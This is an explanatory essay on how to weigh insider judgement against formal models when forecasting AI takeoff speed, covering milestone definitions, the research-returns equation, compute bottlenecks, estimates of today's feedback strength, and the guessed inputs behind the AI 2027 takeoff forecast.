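# How to weigh expert insider judgement against formal models in forecasting AI takeoff speed

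## What takeoff speed means and who forecasts it

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities advance once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. "AI research" here means all the work that goes into improving AI, including engineering. It covers inventing algorithms, writing and debugging training code, running experiments, and preparing data. Many sources call it AI R&D. AI systems already do a good part of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showing that AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

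Writing code is only part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. A company's research might meet this definition without being automated, because regulation or slow adoption kept people in the work.

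### Two ways to state a speed

Some forecasters measure takeoff speed as the time between two milestones. Tom Davidson, who built one of the early formal models of takeoff, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to the summary in *the ai explosion might never happen*. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast otherwise.

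Others express takeoff speed as a multiple of an earlier pace of progress. Chan and colleagues start from recent estimates of the returns to research effort, which measure whether a growing automated workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty of new discoveries. They calculate that if those returns held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

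Takeoff speed is different from a timeline, which gives the date at which AI reaches a milestone. People who agree on that date can still disagree widely about the speed. Suppose that Ana and Ben both expect an automated coder, meaning AI that fully automates the coding in AI research, on 1 January 2029. They also agree that getting from there to AI that can do all white-collar work would take five years if research continued at its pace before coding was automated. Ana thinks that research will run ten times faster once the coding is automated, so she expects the second milestone in July 2029. Ben thinks that scarce computing power and the tasks still left to humans will keep research at its old pace, so he expects it in January 2034.

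Converting one form into the other takes care because the pace can change along the way. Suppose Carla expects research to start at twice the old pace and to double its pace every six months after that. Research would then cover the same five years' worth of progress in about 13 months, and by the end its pace would be nearly nine times the old one. It would be accurate to quote her as predicting either a twofold or a ninefold speed-up, so a multiple is only clear if the forecaster says when it applies and what it multiplies.

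Milestones need the same care. Several of the milestones below come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Parity and supremacy come from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the research nonprofit METR, and ASARA comes from Davidson and his co-authors. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects most of the definitions.

| Milestone | What AI can do when it arrives |
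|---|---|
| Automated coder | Do all the coding in AI research |
| Parity | Contribute so much that removing the AIs would slow a field more than removing all the humans |
| Supremacy | Run a field so well that removing the humans would raise its productivity |
| AI systems for AI R&D automation (ASARA) | Stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies |
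| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate all white-collar work |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Far outdo the best human at every cognitive task |

Even a single term can change meaning. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher gave no figures for speed or number of agents, but its December 2025 definition requires the AI to work 30 times faster than the best human, with 30 times as many agents. Davidson and Thomas Houlden likewise tightened ASARA to mean 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A forecaster who measures takeoff from the stricter definition starts counting later, when more of the speed-up has already happened, and will tend to report a shorter takeoff for the same imagined future.

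### Insiders and modellers

An insider here is a researcher, engineer or manager at a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that train the most capable models, who has access to unreleased models and internal data. Insiders see the automation of AI research firsthand. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most of the research takes place within the frontier labs, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how quickly it is accelerating. Insiders usually forecast by weighing what they have seen and naming a date or a speed-up multiple. They do not have to write down the steps that led from their observations to the forecast, and often could not.

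A formal takeoff model is a set of equations or a simulation that derives takeoff speed from stated assumptions about labour, computing power ("compute") and the returns to research. Because the steps are explicit, a critic can change one assumption and see how much the result changes. But modellers lack the data they need. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public figures on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems that do research, a quantity central to the subject, and found none.

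Not everyone is clearly an insider or a modeller. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, so its staff saw what insiders see without working there. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) see less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The paper by Chan and colleagues has Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI among its authors, along with Davidson and the economist Anton Korinek, who both build formal models. Korinek himself has posts at the University of Virginia and at Anthropic. "Insider" and "modeller" therefore better describe two ways of reaching an answer than two separate groups of people.

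### Three questions that disputes run together

People who argue about takeoff are often arguing about different things:

1. How much does AI speed up AI research today?
2. When will AI research be fully automated?
3. How fast will progress go after that?

Only today's speed-up can be measured, and only partly. METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The first figure describes how fast the models improve and the second how productive employees think they are, so they are not competing estimates of the same quantity.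 The benchmark figure also concerns "well specified tasks", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, and so leaves out much of what makes research hard.

Full automation has not happened yet, but we can track progress towards it through the share of research work that AI completes and the length of the tasks it can handle. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such a forecast can be publicly shown to be wrong within a few years.

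Nobody, including insiders, has data on the speed of AI progress after full automation, because nobody has observed an AI company whose research ran without human researchers. Modellers use historical data instead. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI research effort would achieve from data on what past effort achieved, when humans did most of the thinking. To do this, they have to assume that both kinds of effort act on the stock of existing algorithms in the same way.

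A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not by itself show that a takeoff has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback from better AI to better research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

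The present speed-up still informs forecasts on the other questions. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, provided that the acceleration compounds. METR measured only the pace so far, and nearly all of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about whether the acceleration compounds.

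### Acceleration, explosion and "recursive self-improvement"

Self-sustaining acceleration is the most precise term in use for compounding progress. Cunningham and colleagues use it for cases where AI systems are enough to keep AI progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The efficiency of AI algorithms can be treated as a stock, to which research adds a flow of improvements. Better algorithms produce better AI, which helps find the next improvements, but these are harder to find because the easy ones have already been made. If a 1% rise in the stock raises the flow by more than 1%, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. If the flow rises by exactly 1%, growth stays exponential. If it rises by less, growth slows unless somebody adds researchers or chips.

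Under this definition, the acceleration can be small: an annual growth rate that rose from 50% to 51% because of the feedback alone would qualify. It can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until that part nears a ceiling. For instance, if low-level code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, perfecting it can at most double the output.

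A software-driven intelligence explosion, by contrast, is defined by the size of the acceleration. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they call it software-driven if better software alone causes it, without more or better chips. They focus on this version because a company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware must first be manufactured. A large acceleration need not be self-sustaining. They estimate that one developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. A workforce of that size might produce a great leap in progress and then run into diminishing returns.

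"Intelligence explosion" also has a second technical meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger condition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) identifies a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. He also argues that growth can approach such an asymptote only if the time needed for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A person can therefore consistently reject an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense and still expect years of progress in a few months.

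"Recursive self-improvement" is a looser term than any of these. In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill compared how people use it and found that everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk count any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, both of Anthropic, reserve the term for AI that develops its own successor fully autonomously, which they said in June 2026 had not yet happened. By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way at every company whose engineers code with AI.

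Clark has used "recursive self-improvement" both ways. Cunningham's longer survey quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity gains compound. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* instead separates an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build other, better AIs, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that the field uses the same terms for fundamentally different ambitions. Cunningham and Whitfill stopped using the phrase as a technical term and ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That seems right, since a claim that recursive self-improvement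 "has begun" can be trivially true or false depending on what the speaker means.

### Why an average does not settle the matter

Forecasters disagree even when the terms are clear. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point gain in AI capability has been raising research productivity by roughly 9%, but that self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15%.

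Both could be right, because Clark's number concerns a date and theirs concerns the current strength of a feedback loop. They believe the loop is getting stronger and accept that it might cross the threshold soon. A date and a percentage can't be averaged, so anyone who wants to combine the two first has to turn them into answers to the same question.

Even when two forecasters answer the same question, as Ana and Ben did, their simple average depends on whether takeoff speed is expressed as an interval or a multiple. The mean of their intervals, six months and five years, is 33 months. The mean of their multiples, ten and one, is 5.5, and at that pace the same progress takes 11 months, a third as long.

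Averaging two forecasts also helps most when their errors are independent, and here they are not. The 9% relies on AI engineers' reports of their own gains, so if the engineers overestimate those gains, both the model's result and their own forecasts will be too high. Clark says he reasoned mainly from public information, much of it benchmark results that any modeller can read. Equal weights also ignore differences in what each side can know. An insider can report directly how much AI helps with research this month, but has seen no more of a fully automated lab than the modeller has.

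## How formal takeoff models work

Nobody has observed a fully automated lab, so modellers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation by human researchers. It relates the pace of discovery to the amount of research under way and to how much researchers have already discovered. Takeoff modellers add the assumption that AI does the research, so better AI means more research.

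### The core equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and R for research effort, the amount of useful work that goes into improving it. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software improves at this rate:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the improvement per unit of time. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more progress a larger workforce makes. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is 1 or less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If β is 0, a fixed team improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

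Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, R^λ / A^β. More research effort raises the growth rate, and better software lowers it because the easy improvements have already been made. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. When research effort doubles, growth speeds up, and r is the number of times software can then double before growth falls back to its old rate. If r is 2, software can double twice, and if r is 0.5, it can complete only half a doubling.

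So far, the model doesn't connect research effort to AI. With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and a software improvement halves the compute needed to run each AI researcher. The company can then run twice as many, so R doubles whenever A doubles. Chan and colleagues write this as R = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes k^λ × A^(λ−β).

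This is why the threshold is at r = 1. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. For example, let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, so that r is 2. When software becomes four times as good, the automated workforce is four times as large but improvements are only twice as hard to find, so the growth rate doubles. Swap the two exponents, so that r is 0.5, and the same fourfold improvement halves the growth rate. If the exponents are equal, growth stays constant. (Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 there too, but other values don't match: the first example has an r of 1.5 in his notation.)

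The weakest step is R = kA. It makes sense if A measures how efficiently a company can run AI of a given ability. But much software progress makes AI more capable, which gives a company better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this raises research effort in the same proportion, which they admit is questionable. Ord points out that a model of growing efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of labour and leaves out gains in intelligence. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because a company could also use its automated workforce to make AI smarter.

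### What the estimates of r imply

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so in those subfields the data are consistent with progress that fades after full automation.

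To get from r to a speed, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from recent estimates that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, growth is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

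This result depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that adding researchers makes each one less productive. If we lower λ to 1 and adjust β to keep r the same, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The starting pace also affects the timing. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, doubling about every seven and a half months. With that starting pace and the original exponents, the tenfold acceleration takes about 29 months.

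The calculation assumes that r stays constant over all nine doublings, which make software 512 times as good. If we kept adding ever shorter doublings, software would become infinitely good before month 19. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They also note that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth being modelled here.

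The historical estimates have known biases in both directions. Companies were rapidly adding compute while their researchers improved the software, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to software may have come from compute. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower than the estimates suggest. But most estimates leave out gains from better tools and from further training after the main run, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the authors who published in each subfield, which could bias the result either way.

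Diminishing returns to research count against acceleration only if β is larger than λ, but critics sometimes argue from diminishing returns alone. According to the summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. That finding means only that β is above 0, and in the estimates above, β is about 1 while r is still above 1.

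### Compute for experiments

The core equation also leaves out the chips on which researchers run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add them by making research effort depend on both labour and compute. The model's results then depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other.

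If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully so that fewer are needed. An explosion then requires λ to be greater than β, as before. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a constant team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

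They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A lab that can easily replace labour with compute should then shift its spending heavily towards compute. The labs did so, and the resulting estimate of σ was about 2.6. At that value, a shortage of compute would not block an intelligence explosion.

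Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current training runs. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because frontier runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more frontier-sized experiments.

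Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run therefore rests on an assumption, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.6 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to distinguish from it.

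The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the lab's ability to do this would have to keep improving. Suppose a lab can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run. It can run a thousand times as many, but if frontier runs grow tenfold, each experiment must also be ten times larger. To escape the bottleneck, the lab would have to learn from an ever smaller fraction of a frontier run. Automated researchers might find a way to do that, but no outsider has data that would settle whether they can.

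### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Developers have got around this in mathematics and coding by training models on whether their attempts at problems succeed. This method suits AI research because an AI agent can change code, run it and see whether it works better. The equivalent test in biology may take weeks in a laboratory.

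Progress might therefore accelerate in some fields and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. Two forecasters could then report very different speeds for the same events if one measures takeoff by AI research and the other by all white-collar work.

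Tasks that resist automation also slow takeoff. Suppose AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous and humans do the other 10% at their usual pace. If the research can't go ahead without the human part, it can run at most ten times as fast as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem by separating two effects that the core equation combines in A. Efficiency gains let AI do more work on tasks it can already do, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. Since research needs both kinds of task, efficiency gains alone help less and less while some tasks still require humans.

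How much hard-to-automate tasks slow takeoff depends on how fast their share shrinks. In a model that covers both chips and software, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found that sufficiently fast automation could in principle produce an explosion despite such tasks. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect, because there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

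Training time could also limit how fast software improves, because frontier training runs can take three months or more. In the tenfold calculation above, the last four of the nine doublings together take just over three months, so software would have to improve sixteenfold during a single training run. Companies could avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

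In the core equation, every improvement feeds back into research instantly. Ord replaces this with a series of steps, each lasting one "generation time", the time it takes for better AI to improve research and for that research to produce better AI. If the rate of improvement rises with the square of A, instant feedback makes A infinite at a definite date, while with steps of fixed length A grows extremely fast but is finite at every date.

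If each step takes less time than the last, infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Once the steps reach a minimum length, because a factory or a training run can't go any faster, only a finite number of further steps can fit into a finite time.

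Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely, and sketches a takeoff in phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, then settles into a much faster but steady exponential when the generation time stops falling, and finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. Knowing r is therefore not enough to forecast takeoff speed. Two forecasters who agree that r is 1.4 could still disagree about the peak pace of AI research if one thinks a generation must take at least a month and the other thinks it could take only a day. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report their generation times.

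### How strong the feedback is today

The core equation in this form applies only after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues built a model that also covers the period in which humans still do part of the research. It has two main production functions, which are formulas that relate inputs to an output:

- Human researchers and AI capabilities, together with the existing stock of algorithms, produce algorithmic improvements.
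- Algorithmic efficiency and training compute produce AI capabilities.

Better algorithms affect later improvements both directly and by making AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms directly raise the flow of improvements by 0.5% and also make AI 2% more capable, and that each 1% of capability raises the flow by another 0.4%. The total elasticity is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. Since this is more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

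To compare the condition with data, they assume that human and AI research combine into a single quantity of research effort. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. The return to research, which is r in the core equation.
2. The rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable.
3. The rise in AI capability when algorithms become more efficient.

Chan and colleagues assume that R = kA, which makes the product of the last two factors equal to 1, so the only remaining condition is that r is above 1. Before full automation, all three factors matter.

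Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. A regression of the index on training compute gives 6.5, so each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

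Their estimate of 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points while this gain built up, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and that research effort rises by less than productivity because staff are only one input. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

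On these figures, today's feedback would have to become about 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in a guest post in September 2026 that it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong. Modest changes to the inputs are enough to get from one figure to the other, without any new theory. The table puts different inputs into Cunningham and colleagues' formula and keeps everything else the same.

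| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Strength of feedback (above 1 is self-sustaining) | Strengthening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 6.3 times | 4 times | 0.95 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 | None |

The first row uses Cunningham and colleagues' own inputs. The next two use the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Naam's range corresponds to research effort rising by about 1.3 to 1.6 times, so a reader who trusts the low end of that survey more than Anthropic's engineers will reach roughly the same conclusion as he does.

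Naam's evidence suggests that inputs of this kind should be low. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks, where AI working without human help had an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. The corresponding figure on METR's coding benchmark was three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He accepts that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to be the only reason. I would give this evidence some weight against high estimates of today's feedback. But success without human help is a poor measure of how much AI adds to research, since AI can save a researcher hours on a task that it can't finish alone.

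In the last two rows, by contrast, the feedback is close to the threshold or past it. These rows use faster estimates of algorithmic progress, including the pace from which Chan and colleagues start and an estimate by Ho of tenfold a year. They probably overstate the feedback, because they assume that research inputs still only tripled. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grew faster as well, the return to research was lower. The formula can therefore put the feedback on either side of the threshold, depending on figures that only the companies have.

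All five rows rest on the assumption, built into the 6.5, that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only as far as a company has enough compute to use them. Without more chips, AI would then stop improving no matter how good the algorithms became.

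The calculations share authors as well as assumptions. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of r, the paper on compute bottlenecks and the model of today's feedback, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate research groups would be.

### From an equation to a dated forecast

To forecast when AI will reach each milestone and how long the gaps between them will be, modellers have to simulate the whole path from partial to full automation. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't include this timing.

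In his 2023 compute-centric model, Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Its unit was the "2020-FLOP", one calculation's worth of training with 2020 algorithms. Two of the most important inputs were the effective compute needed to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and the gap between that amount and the amount needed for AI that could do 20% of them. Davidson defined takeoff as starting at the 20% level.

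The simulation runs in small time steps. Spending on chips, chip quality and software quality together determine how large a training run is possible, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Automating those tasks raises economic output and speeds up research on both chips and software, and the results feed into the next step. In the software part of the loop, as *the ai explosion might never happen* summarises it, better software provides more 2020-FLOP, which leads to more software research and then to better software again. Davidson noted that this loop could either die out or keep accelerating.

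This structure explains why his 80% interval for takeoff was so wide, from under a year to over twelve years. If the gap is narrow and feedback is strong, AI has less progress to make before the later milestone and makes it at an accelerating pace, so the two effects multiply to shorten takeoff. A wide gap and weak feedback combine to lengthen it. The model also made takeoff gradual by design, since AI takes over tasks a few at a time and speeds up research well before it can do everything.

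The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, also uses effective compute but focuses on research inside a leading AI company. Its inputs include projections of compute for training and experiments, projections of the number of human researchers, and the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. The modellers extrapolate this trend to estimate how capable AI must be to count as an automated coder.

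Formal takeoff models divide AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the automated coder milestone. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them, until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself with little need for humans and may go on to become superintelligent. The models output dates for these milestones, the time between them, and the pace of software progress along the way.

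At each point in the simulation, human and AI coding labour combines with compute to produce experiments. Research effort depends on the number of experiments and on research taste, which affects how valuable each experiment is. This effort improves the software, with diminishing returns as in the core equation, and better software combines with training compute to produce AI with better coding ability and taste. After coding is fully automated, limited compute for experiments reduces the benefit of faster coding, and further acceleration depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. No benchmark measures research taste on a scale the model can use directly, so the modellers have to rely largely on their own judgement to set its value.

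## How much judgement the models contain

Research taste is only one of the inputs for which takeoff modellers lack data. Many important assumptions in the best-known models came from the modellers' own intuition or from asking researchers at AI companies for theirs, so the difference between a model and an insider's judgement is one of degree.

### Measured, extrapolated and guessed

The AI Futures Project wrote in the post announcing its December 2025 model, the *AI Futures Model*, that data support only some of the values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Lifland, the model's first author, explained the origins of several of these guesses in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The table sorts the main inputs.

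| Input | Kind | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of past models | Measured | METR's tests |
| How fast ideas get harder to find | Extrapolated | The modellers run the simulation from the 2010s and fit it to past progress |
| Future compute and research staff | Extrapolated | The modellers' projections, which assume that growth slows |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Extrapolated by analogy | How fast AI went from poor to expert human level at other skills |
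| Gap in taste between median and best researchers | Guessed | Mostly surveys of other people, including lab staff |
| How much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets | Guessed | Each forecaster's intuition, with some weight on past data |
| Time horizon that an automated coder needs | Guessed | Each forecaster's intuition |
| How skill at AI research translates into general ability | Guessed | A very rough conversion by the modellers |

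Even the measured row contains some judgement, because METR estimates how long a person would need for some tasks instead of timing anyone.

Two of the guesses largely determine when coding becomes fully automated. One is the length of the tasks AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's coders. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is unsure whether an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a month would be enough, or whether the tasks would have to take a person 100 years. Those thresholds are about ten doublings apart, which is five years of progress if task length doubles every six months.

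The other guess is how much the doublings speed up. The modellers assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed fraction of the progress that the previous one took. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland describes how he chose this fraction. He first estimated how hard it was to get from some task lengths to others, without looking at what fraction his estimates implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied 0.93, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 0.7. He settled on 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

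These differences change the forecast a lot. Suppose the time horizon doubles in six months at first and effective compute grows steadily. The horizon then becomes infinite, meaning AI can do tasks of any length that humans can, after about seven years with a fraction of 0.93, six years with 0.92, and 20 months with 0.7.

### How AI 2027 arrived at 19 years

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, relied on judgement even more heavily. It assumed that a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human coder but much faster and more cheaply, would arrive in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed stock of chips, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. One milestone was a "superintelligent AI researcher", an AI vastly better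 at AI research than the best human.

| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Speed-up at the start | Median time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0 years, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 times | 0.16 years |

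Every input to the 19-year figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that by the time AI matches the median researcher at the leading company, the field will have accumulated a stock of ten years' worth of research at its 2025 pace. They guessed that humans would need five more years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher, which raises the stock to 15 years, or 1.5 times its starting size. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so the stock has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, to 33.75 years. Subtracting the first 15 years leaves 18.75, or about 19.

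Raising the guess from five years to ten would have raised the result from 19 years to 60. A guess of one year gives 2.3 years, and a guess of 25 gives 394. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for this guess was 1 to 25 years, so their uncertainty about this one number accounts for nearly all of the published range of 2.3 to 380 years. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

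Three forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the same step would take humans alone 11.5 years. But they thought it would take a year with AI's help, about three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, so they must have expected AI to speed up the research much less.

The speed-ups also came from judgement, some of it from insiders. Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. In one, they listed the ways such an AI would help and multiplied their guesses for each, but they rejected the result, 417, because it felt too high. The other two methods used surveys of researchers and gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25.

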